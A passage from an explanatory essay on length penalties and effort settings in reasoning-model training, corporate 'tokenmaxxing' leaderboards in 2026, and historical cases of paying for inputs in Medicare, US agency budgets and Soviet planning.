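| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3%, 24.6% | 26.7%, 36.7% | 14,900, 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0%, 38.8% | 60.0%, 60.0% | 17,700, 11,200 |
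| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4%, 46.7% | 66.7%, 70.0% | 9,100, 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8%, 76.3% | 90.0%, 86.7% | 20,900, 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8%, 67.1% | 86.7%, 83.3% | 17,900, 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8%, 60.8% | 83.3%, 76.7% | 6,900, 5,100 |

Average accuracy held steady or rose for every model, and responses became 23% to 47% shorter. But the three strongest models solved fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. The drops were only one or two problems out of 30, so this is weak evidence that a length penalty can make a model more consistent while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

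How well a penalty appears to work also depends on the token limit used in testing. When Wu, Xu and colleagues compared several penalties, their version of the Kimi k1.5 reward did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens per response, but its accuracy stagnated or collapsed on some tests with a limit of 32,000.

### Effort settings in current models

Many commercial models now let the user choose how much the model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, lists several of these settings. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, and Anthropic's Claude accepts one from low to max. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, offer low, high and max, and default to max. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3 scores 31.4% at high effort with about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at max with about 75,000.

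*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how a developer can train an effort setting with a length penalty. During training, each prompt states an effort level, and the penalty per token falls exponentially as that level rises. The model learns how much reasoning is worth the penalty at each level. The software doesn't directly compare responses written at different levels, so a long response at high effort doesn't lose to a short one at low effort. DeepSeek's public service, launched in September 2026, translates low, high and max into levels 50, 75 and 100.

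*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of an effort setting and a penalty for each token. Its effort setting also controls the token budget. The finished model's score on the programming test DeepSWE rose with effort up to a setting of 512, where it reached 41%.

Other developers vary the length penalty with the difficulty of the question. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a penalty that is weaker for correct answers to questions the model rarely solves, although a response that reaches the maximum length always receives the full penalty. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports alternating between phases with and without a penalty. In the phases with one, only responses that exceed their token budget are penalised, and the penalty grows with the share of attempts that solve the question.

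Some penalties target particular words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that reduces the reward for right answers containing words such as "wait" and "hmm", the opposite of the word reward in the STILL report. The penalty doesn't apply to maths and reasoning tasks, where such words may be a legitimate part of the response. Researchers have published little direct evidence on whether shortened reasoning is less informative to readers.

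## Companies that ranked employees by AI tokens used

In early 2026, while some developers were training models to use fewer tokens, some of the largest technology companies were encouraging their employees to use more. Internal dashboards ranked staff by how many tokens they used, and the heaviest users could win titles or badges. Trying to climb these rankings became known as "tokenmaxxing", and some employees did it by giving AI tools work that nobody needed.

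Memos and company statements document the rankings, the later limits and the official reasons for both. The evidence of padding comes almost entirely from unnamed employees who spoke to journalists. It shows that padding happened at several companies, but not how common it was.

### Meta

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of AI token use called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), it tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The news outlet The Information revealed the leaderboard in April 2026.

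The leaderboard recorded just over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user averaged 281 billion. If that figure also covers 30 days, it is more than 100,000 tokens every second, which would take many agents running at once. Munis estimates that this user could have cost Meta over $1.4 million, at $5 per million tokens. At the same price, the whole company's use would have cost about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates the company's total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but expects that Meta paid far less.

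The leaderboard gave out only titles, but employees had other reasons to want a high count. Meta's head of personnel had told them in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and token use is much easier to see than impact. In January, the company also introduced much larger bonuses for its best performers.

The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little result, and that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One engineer blamed careless AI-written code for some service outages. Another speculated that Meta wanted the extra activity as training data for its next coding model, though this fits poorly with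 reports that one employee built the leaderboard independently.

The leaderboard went offline within two days of The Information's report because, according to its closing notice, people had shared its data outside the company. Meta said the employee had taken it down by choice, not at the company's request. Gergely suspects Meta had realised how much waste the leaderboard was causing, but neither official explanation mentions waste.

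Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". The memo was sent in April, according to 卜's article *亚马逊之后，Meta也限制AI使用量了* on a Chinese financial news site.

### Amazon

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Its leaderboard, KiroRank, scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. According to Tech News Day's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026), heavy users also earned badges called PhoneTool awards.

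Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they believed managers were watching the numbers anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). One told the Financial Times that people were using an internal agent called MeshClaw just to raise their token use. 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* reports that another employee admitted cheating after managers said they weren't using AI enough. If that account is accurate, keeping token counts out of formal reviews did not remove the pressure, because managers could still act on low use.

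Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May, saying in an internal announcement that the leaderboard had met its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, came close to confirming this when he told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the leaderboard was a beta version that only some employees had used.

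In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and new guidelines for their role. Terkowitz (2026) introduced the memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In the memo, engineering leaders called counts of tokens and code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. The guidelines focus on results for customers, the business and the team, and don't try to define good use of AI. Amazon asks engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools to document why and tell a manager.

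The leaders still wrote in the memo that engineers could appropriately use the counts, with care, when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. In June, Amazon had told Fortune that it discouraged using tokens to measure developers' productivity. Employees had worried in May about whether the counts would affect formal reviews or promotions, and Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, notes that the memo leaves this open.

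### Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft had run a token leaderboard since January. Gergely reports that some of the company's most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code, and that vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings made the top 20.

One Microsoft engineer described padding their token use to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI, rather than to win. The methods included asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, having the agent build prototypes to throw away, and giving it jobs that would have been faster to do by hand, then watching it fail.

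At Salesforce, a desktop widget showed each engineer's spending beside an expected minimum, which Gergely puts at $170 a month. Another tool let engineers look up what any colleague had spent. An engineer there said many people used it to find the average and then spent slightly more.

Aiming above the average can keep raising it, much as GRPO can keep lengthening responses when longer ones score above their group's average. If everyone used 10% more tokens each month than the previous month's average, token use would roughly triple in a year, even if the work stayed the same.

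### The case for counting tokens

Companies that counted tokens mostly wanted people to try the tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's incentive was unhealthy. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) reports that about 30% of developers in a survey by the software research programme DORA trusted AI output only a little or not at all. A leaderboard gives sceptics a low-stakes reason to experiment, and it can identify heavy users who may have methods worth teaching.

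As with a bonus for tool calls, this argument supports rewarding early attempts, not ever-increasing use. Amazon's weekly target does this better than a ranking, because an employee who has used AI once in a week gains nothing under the target by using it again that week.

A second argument is that results are hard to measure. Amazon's leaders wrote that long-term outcomes arrive late and are difficult to separate from other trends, so the company had sometimes counted inputs instead.

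Shopify's experience gives some support to both arguments. Its 2025 leaderboard is the earliest Gergely knows of. The company's head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, used it to find the heaviest users and ask what they were building. Shopify later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Gergely thinks the leaderboard worked, partly because someone was likely to notice if the top users padded their usage, but his account relies mainly on Thawar's description. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

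Other executives defended heavy spending because they thought it paid for itself. Bosworth said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive. He called this "easy money" and said the spending should continue with "no limit."

The most quoted remark of this kind came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many AI models run on. In March 2026, he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Reports differ on whether he meant per month or per year, and the versions in Munis and The Decoder don't give a period. A year is much more likely, because days earlier, at Nvidia's annual conference, Huang had imagined giving every engineer an "annual token budget" worth about half of base pay, and $250,000 is half of $500,000. Spending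 $250,000 a month would come to $3 million a year, six times the engineer's salary.

Even as a yearly figure, Huang's number is far above ordinary use. About 350 Microsoft employees entered their AI spending in a shared spreadsheet. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*, gives the median as roughly $300 per 28 days, or about $3,900 a year. Huang's figure is 64 times that. One person reported spending $28,000 in 28 days, which is above Huang's rate. The sample is small and self-selected, so the true median could be quite different.

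### Token use and useful output

None of these companies has published figures showing whether employees who use more tokens get more useful work done. Bosworth's example is one engineer, whom he picked because of the engineer's results.

Amazon's leaders made the strongest claim, writing that input counts correlate well with the outputs that matter and that they expect this to continue for some time. Their reasons were that the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more, and that those "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics" are falling behind. They published no numbers, and the second reason is partly circular, because a team that doesn't increase its output metrics will do badly on them.

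The correlation may still be real, but it wouldn't show that more tokens cause better work. Strong engineers may have adopted the tools first, and busy teams use more of everything, including tokens. The correlation can also weaken once employees start using tokens just to raise their count. The link between length and accuracy sometimes weakened in a similar way when developers rewarded models for length.

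The evidence on the other side isn't much better. Conaway writes that the teams with the largest token budgets often deliver only slightly more software at ten times the cost, but he takes this claim from a post on the blogging site Medium, not from DORA's own surveys. The accounts from Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce describe individual behaviour, so they can't be used to calculate an average.

The Codex experiments by Lyu and colleagues are more informative, because they compared different amounts of AI use on the same programming tasks. Subagents multiplied the cost for a small gain in scores, even though nobody was trying to inflate token use. But the agents worked without human involvement, so the results don't directly apply to an engineer choosing which jobs to delegate.

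At Shopify, Thawar also found it more interesting to see who used the most expensive tokens than who spent the most overall, because the people using expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. This is one manager's impression, and employees could easily exploit such a measure by choosing the most expensive model for every question.

### From rewarding use to capping it

By June 2026, companies were limiting the spending they had recently encouraged. Meta warned some 6,000 employees that internal AI use was on course to cost billions of dollars that year, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. Individuals and teams could not see or control their usage. Meta built a dashboard called AI Gateway to track spending, planned automatic alerts for unusual spikes, and scheduled formal token budgets to start in 2027.

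Uber and the software company ServiceNow each used up their whole 2026 budget for Anthropic's tools within the first few months of the year. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Uber, AT&T and Walmart among the companies that then capped employees' use. Constantin notes that agents that call a model repeatedly had tripled companies' AI bills even as the price of each token collapsed. A company could therefore exceed its budget through ordinary work, so an overrun like Uber's is not evidence that employees padded their token use.

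Microsoft followed in August. Jay Parikh, an executive vice-president, wrote in a memo to staff, "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for." The company gave each division a token budget and switched to a cheaper default model, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*.

A cap limits the bill, but it measures results no better than a leaderboard, because both count tokens. In this invented example, three engineers do the following in a month, and their company then caps each engineer's spending at $1,000.

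| Engineer | Useful spending | Padding | Place on leaderboard | Spending under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $0 | 3rd | $300, all useful |
| B | $3,000 | $0 | 2nd | $1,000, all useful |
| C | $300 | $3,700 | 1st | $300 useful, $700 padding |

The cap cuts padding from $3,700 to $700, but also useful spending from $3,600 to $1,600. The last column assumes that C still wants to look busy. If the leaderboard was C's only reason for padding, closing it would remove all $3,700 of waste without affecting B, and a cap added afterward would restrict only B.

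A cap can still be useful. Some of B's $3,000 may have bought work worth less than it cost, and a limit gives B a reason to drop the least valuable part. A budget for a whole division, like Microsoft's, is more flexible than a limit for each person, because managers can move A's unused money to B. But they need to know that B's work is worth more than C's, and token counts don't measure the value of work.

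Caps also catch accidental spending. Shopify cuts off an employee's access when daily spending spikes, and the employee can restore it if the spike was deliberate. Thawar said this had stopped runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's systems.

Some companies have tried to measure something closer to results. Amazon adopted "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This resembles a training bonus for using tools that is given only when the answer is correct. Engineers can no longer raise their numbers with throwaway prototypes, but those who write equally useful code by hand get no credit. Salesforce introduced Agentic Work Units, which count work that AI has completed. Like Moonshot's bonus for finished subtasks, this count can reward trivial work unless someone checks whether the work was worth doing.

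Conaway recommends tracking cost per accepted change alongside how often code needs rework. This would expose C's prototypes, which nobody accepts, though an engineer could lower the cost per change by splitting one change into five. In its October memo, Amazon advises managers to check whether the heaviest 10% of users are delivering correspondingly more. This approach, which is close to what Thawar was already doing at Shopify, uses the token count only to decide whose work to examine.

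## Paying for inputs in hospitals, government budgets and Soviet planning

Governments paid for inputs long before companies ranked engineers by tokens. Until 1983, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, paid hospitals whatever a patient's care had cost. Most US government agencies still lose any discretionary money they haven't committed by the end of the financial year. Soviet planners judged factories by a total that included the cost of their materials. Researchers have measured the effects of the two American rules using medical records and contract data, but most of the evidence on Soviet factories comes from newspapers, officials' complaints and the memories of former managers.

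### How paying for one task draws effort from another

*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organisations that wanted one kind of behaviour and rewarded another. Orphanages, for example, were supposed to place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige depended largely on how many children lived in the orphanage. This gave directors a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr thought one common cause of such mistakes was that managers are drawn to simple, countable standards.

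Kerr's article consists mostly of examples. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used a mathematical model to work out when a reward of this kind does more harm than good. In the model, a worker has several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. A bonus for a well-measured task makes the worker do more of it, partly by neglecting the rest.

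Suppose a teacher can spend up to 40 hours a week drilling pupils for a test or teaching them to reason. Each activity is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours are worth more than later ones. The school can measure only test scores. A teacher on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer either activity, and so divides the time evenly, as the school asks. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores spends all the time on drilling. In these invented numbers, the results are:

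| Pay | Hours of drilling | Hours of reasoning | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, 40 hours' work | 20 | 20 | 89 |
| Bonus for test scores, 40 hours' work | 40 | 0 | 63 |
| Fixed salary, 20 hours' work | 10 | 10 | 63 |

The bonus loses almost a third of the value of the teacher's work, even though test scores rise. It is worth paying only if a teacher on a fixed salary would work less than half as many hours.

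Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when tasks compete for a worker's effort, the bonus for a measurable task should shrink as the other tasks get harder to measure, sometimes to zero. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, and pay a bonus only to the people whose tasks can all be measured.

### Medicare's switch to a fixed price

Under Medicare's old rule, a hospital that spent $500 keeping a patient another day could recover the $500. The prospective payment system replaced that rule with a fixed price for each case, so the hospital now bears the cost of the extra day itself. The price depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category based on the main diagnosis and, for many conditions, whether the patient has complications.

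The hospital's incentives therefore changed much as a model's would if its developer replaced a reward for each token with a penalty. Neither payment rule depended on whether the patient recovered, so the new one created an obvious risk that hospitals would send patients home too soon.

Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation*, looked for this in the records of 14,012 Medicare patients hospitalized with one of five serious conditions in 1981–82 or 1985–86. After the change, stays were 24% shorter, and the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%. This drop is weak evidence of better care, because a patient who leaves sooner is more likely to die somewhere else. The share who died within 180 days of admission is a fairer measure. Adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, it hardly changed, from 29.6% before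 to 29.0% after.

*Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006), a summary of the same research project, reports that the share of patients discharged in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, after the payment change. Kosecoff and colleagues (1990), who studied discharges for the project, found that the increase was mainly among patients who went home. About 10% of those patients were unstable before the change and 15% after. Within 90 days of discharge, 16% of unstable patients had died, compared with 10% of stable ones.

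The extra unstable discharges could have caused deaths without visibly raising the overall death rate. If being unstable at discharge caused the whole gap between 16% and 10%, then 3 more unstable patients per 100 would mean about 2 more deaths per 1,000 patients discharged. A general improvement in medicine could easily hide an increase that small. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990) found in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation* that hospital care had already been improving before 1983. They still concluded, partly from studies of trends over time, that the payment change had not affected mortality.

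The whole country changed systems at once, so Draper and colleagues had no unaffected hospitals for comparison. *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* partly solves this problem by comparing hospitals that received less money per patient under the new prices with hospitals that received more. In hospitals whose average price fell, more of the deaths happened in hospital or soon after discharge. The difference in mortality had disappeared one or two years after discharge, so lower prices seem to have hastened some deaths. The study also attributes a rise in readmissions to the end of payment for each additional treatment, whereas Draper and colleagues found no change in readmissions for any of the five conditions they studied.

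On this evidence, the old rule paid for many hospital days that did little to keep patients alive. The new rule removed those days and slowed the growth in Medicare's costs, but it also removed some days that patients needed.

### How hospitals moved patients into better-paid categories

A hospital can also earn more under the fixed-price system by recording a patient as a more expensive case. Researchers call this upcoding or "DRG creep". *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* traces the second term to Simborg, who defined it as a hospital's deliberate shift in reported cases to increase its payments. Later researchers often use "upcoding" more broadly, to include recording real complications that hospitals had previously left out.

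Medicare tracks the average price category of its patients with a number called the case mix index. To find out why it was rising, Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) had the charts of 7,887 patients coded again. About two-thirds of the increase between 1986 and 1987 was real, meaning that patients had become more complex to treat. Most of the rest came from more complete recording. Their second study, *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), found that only half of the next year's increase was real. The index rose by about 3.3% that year, which raised payments to hospitals by $1.5 billion, roughly $750 million of it because of changes in coding and administration.

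A price change in 1988 provides better evidence that hospitals were responding to money. Many categories came in pairs, with a better-paid one for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and another for younger patients without complications. Medicare then dropped the age rule because older patients without complications cost about the same as younger ones. It also recalculated the prices, which rose by 11% on average for the better-paid category and fell by 6% for the other.

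In an invented example, a pair of categories paid $4,000 and $2,500 before the change and would pay $4,440 and $2,350 after it. Recording a complication would then add $2,090 to the payment instead of $1,500. For a patient over 70, who had previously qualified for the higher price by age alone, it would add $2,090 instead of nothing.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the categories whose prices had risen most, and that for-profit hospitals did this more than others. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of this research, *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), puts the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year. Hospitals spent the extra money on patient care in general, but did not give noticeably more care to patients with the affected diagnoses.

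Hospitals still have an incentive to upcode. Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024), in *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges*, studied nearly 38 million hospital stays in five states. Between 2011 and 2019, stays coded at the highest level of severity rose from 17.2 to 24.2 per 1,000 residents, or 41%. The average stay remained 4.9 days, which is surprising if patients were much sicker. Crespin and colleagues predicted that the rate would have risen to only 19.4, or 13%, if coding habits had stayed as they were in 2011. They estimate that the difference was associated with $14.6 billion in payments from Medicare and other insurers in 2019.

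They call their estimate an upper limit, because the records don't capture everything about a patient's health and some of the unexplained growth may reflect sicker patients. But the estimate could also be too low. Their adjustment for health uses conditions that hospitals themselves record, so more thorough coding could make patients look sicker and hide some of the upcoding.

Hospital records can change quickly. Among patients admitted for heart failure, the share with a code for a particular acute form of the condition rose from 2.7% in 2016 to 20.6% in 2019. Some of the increase may reflect more accurate record-keeping, and hospital data alone can't distinguish that from fraud.

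### Budgets that expire at the end of the year

Medicare's old rule reimbursed hospitals for what they had already spent. Many government budgets also encourage spending, because an agency loses whatever it doesn't spend. In the United States, most agencies must commit their discretionary money by 30 September or return it to the Treasury. Congress may also give an agency a smaller budget the next year if it takes leftover money as a sign that the agency needed less.

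Liebman and Mahoney (2013) explain in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* why even a well-run agency would rush to spend at the end of the year. It doesn't know what emergencies the year will bring, so it holds some money back. If no emergency comes, the reserve is about to expire, and even a poor project is worth more to the agency than returning the money. Suppose $1 million remains in the last week, and the best available project would produce only $400,000 of benefit. The agency would still fund the project, because it gains nothing by saving taxpayers the $1 million.

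They tested this on 14.6 million federal purchases between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. If agencies had spread their purchases evenly, they would have spent 1.9% of the money each week, but they spent 8.7% in the last week of the financial year. The surge appeared at every major agency and was large for construction, office furniture and information technology, which agencies can often buy when they choose. It was almost absent for fuel, because the law forbids agencies to stock up on next year's routine supplies with this year's money.

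A former purchasing officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every 30 September at 9 p.m., when the financial year had just ended on the East Coast, he got a call asking whether he could use any money in the three hours he had left. The contract data fit his story. On the last day of the financial year, spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts under $100,000, which receive less scrutiny, was 75% higher than expected. Larger contracts showed no such increase.

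A surge isn't necessarily wasteful, since an agency can prepare good projects in advance and fund them if money remains. To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used government ratings of 686 large technology projects with a planned cost of $130 billion. The ratings combined cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Projects begun in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score. At 2.2 times the odds, a 10% chance of a poor score would become about 20%.

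The economists published a revised version of the study in 2017. In its main comparison, as reported in the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), 25.79% of projects begun in the last week received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3.04% of those begun earlier. The revised study's lowest estimate, adjusted for other differences between projects, was again that the odds of a lower score more than doubled.

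These ratings measure how well agencies carried out their projects, not whether the projects were worth buying. An unnecessary computer system that arrived on time and within budget would score well. Poor ratings could also come from the rush, because the same contracting staff must handle several times the usual volume of purchases in a week. Liebman and Mahoney expected both low-value purchases and rushed contracting, and the ratings don't distinguish between them, but the deadline would be responsible for either.

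One remedy is to let agencies keep what they don't spend. The Department of Justice can move unused money into a fund for technology purchases in the following year. Its technology spending didn't surge at the end of the year, and its technology projects from late in the year were no worse than earlier ones. The department's other spending, which lacks this flexibility, did rise at the end of the year, so better management probably wasn't the only reason technology spending didn't. Liebman and Mahoney warn that the result on quality comes from one agency and a small number of contracts.

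Letting an agency carry unspent money into the next year helps only if Congress doesn't cut its next budget by the same amount. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency that could keep all its savings would get the same value from 87 cents as it now gets from a dollar. Letting agencies keep money for three extra months would achieve almost three-quarters of this gain, because even a short extension lets them avoid the worst purchases. These results are simulated and depend on the assumption that agencies and Congress value the same things.

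### Soviet gross output

Soviet factory managers' bonuses depended mainly on meeting an annual plan. For decades the plan's main target was gross output (*val* in Russian), the value of everything the factory produced, including the materials it had bought from other factories. In *The Problem of "Success Indicators" in Soviet Industry* (1958), the economic historian Alec Nove explained how this rewarded managers for using expensive materials. Planners based prices largely on cost, so a product made from more expensive materials had a higher price and contributed more to the plan.

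Suppose a clothing factory has enough workers to make 1,000 coats a month and must produce 100,000 roubles of gross output. The figures are invented:

| Cloth | Materials per coat | Factory's own work per coat | Gross output | Value added by the factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 40 roubles | 20 roubles | 60,000 roubles | 20,000 roubles |
| Expensive | 90 roubles | 20 roubles | 110,000 roubles | 20,000 roubles |

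The factory does the same work in both cases but meets its plan only with the expensive cloth, whether or not anyone wants expensive coats. Factories also had cost-reduction targets, which should have discouraged using expensive cloth, but managers usually put the output plan first when the two conflicted.

Planners set other targets by physical quantity. In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), Nove described steel sheet, glass and paper that were too thick or heavy because factories' targets were set in tonnes. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were, for the same reason, making chandeliers as heavy as possible. The best-known example, a factory that meets its whole target with one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Nove retold it as a joke about a real problem, but later writers have sometimes presented it as fact.

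Oil exploration is a clearer case of paying for an input. According to Marshall Goldman's *The Enigma of Soviet Petroleum* (1980), drilling crews earned bonuses for the number of metres they drilled. Drilling slows as a hole gets deeper, so crews could earn more by drilling many shallow holes, even where the oil was likely to be deep.

This evidence shows that the distortions existed, but it cannot be used to calculate how much they cost. Soviet newspapers reported the cases scandalous enough to print. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) offers some independent support from interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. They described hoarding materials, rushing to meet the plan at the end of each month (known as storming), and holding back output in good periods because planners would raise the next target if a factory did too well. Similarly, American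 agencies spend their whole budgets because they fear getting a lower one next time.

The government changed the measure more than once to address the problem. A reform in 1965 replaced gross output with sales as the main target. Factories could no longer earn credit for goods that nobody took, but the value of a sale still included the cost of materials, so the expensive coat still counted for more. In 1979, planners promoted a measure called normative net output, which left out materials and credited each product with a standard amount for wages and profit. This removed the advantage of expensive cloth but gave factories a reason to prefer products with a large allowance for labour.

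### When controlling inputs is the best available method

An organisation can pay for results only if it can observe them. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified government agencies by whether managers can observe their staff's work and whether they can observe its results.

| | Managers can see the results | Managers can't see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Managers can see the work | Tax collection | Workplace safety inspection, an army in peacetime |
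| Managers can't easily see the work | An army at war | Teaching, police patrols |

An army in peacetime can't find out whether its training would win a war, but officers can check that soldiers train, maintain their equipment and follow procedures. Wilson observed that managers in this position concentrate on how people do their work. The alternative may be a made-up measure of results or no control at all, so this focus can be reasonable even when it looks like bureaucratic fussiness. Once a war begins, results become visible and commanders have less need to insist on procedure.

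Medicare's old rule had some merit on these grounds. Hospitals could recover the cost of every day of care, so they had no financial reason to discharge an unstable patient. Medicare also had no routine way to learn how patients fared after discharge, so Draper and colleagues had to collect detailed records from 300 hospitals. The value of government purchases is also hard to observe, which helps explain why Congress controls how much agencies spend and when. Letting agencies carry over unspent money improves their incentives without requiring anyone to measure results.

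The defence is much weaker for Soviet gross output. Customers who wore the coats or installed the steel sheets could tell whether they were any good, but the planning system gave them little influence over what factories made or what managers earned.

Wilson's argument also supports requiring an input more than paying for each unit of it. A safety agency can't easily tell which accidents its inspectors have prevented, so it can require them to complete a checklist at every site. An inspector gains nothing by completing the same checklist twice. If the agency paid for each completed checklist, inspectors would have a reason to choose small, safe workplaces that they could inspect quickly.
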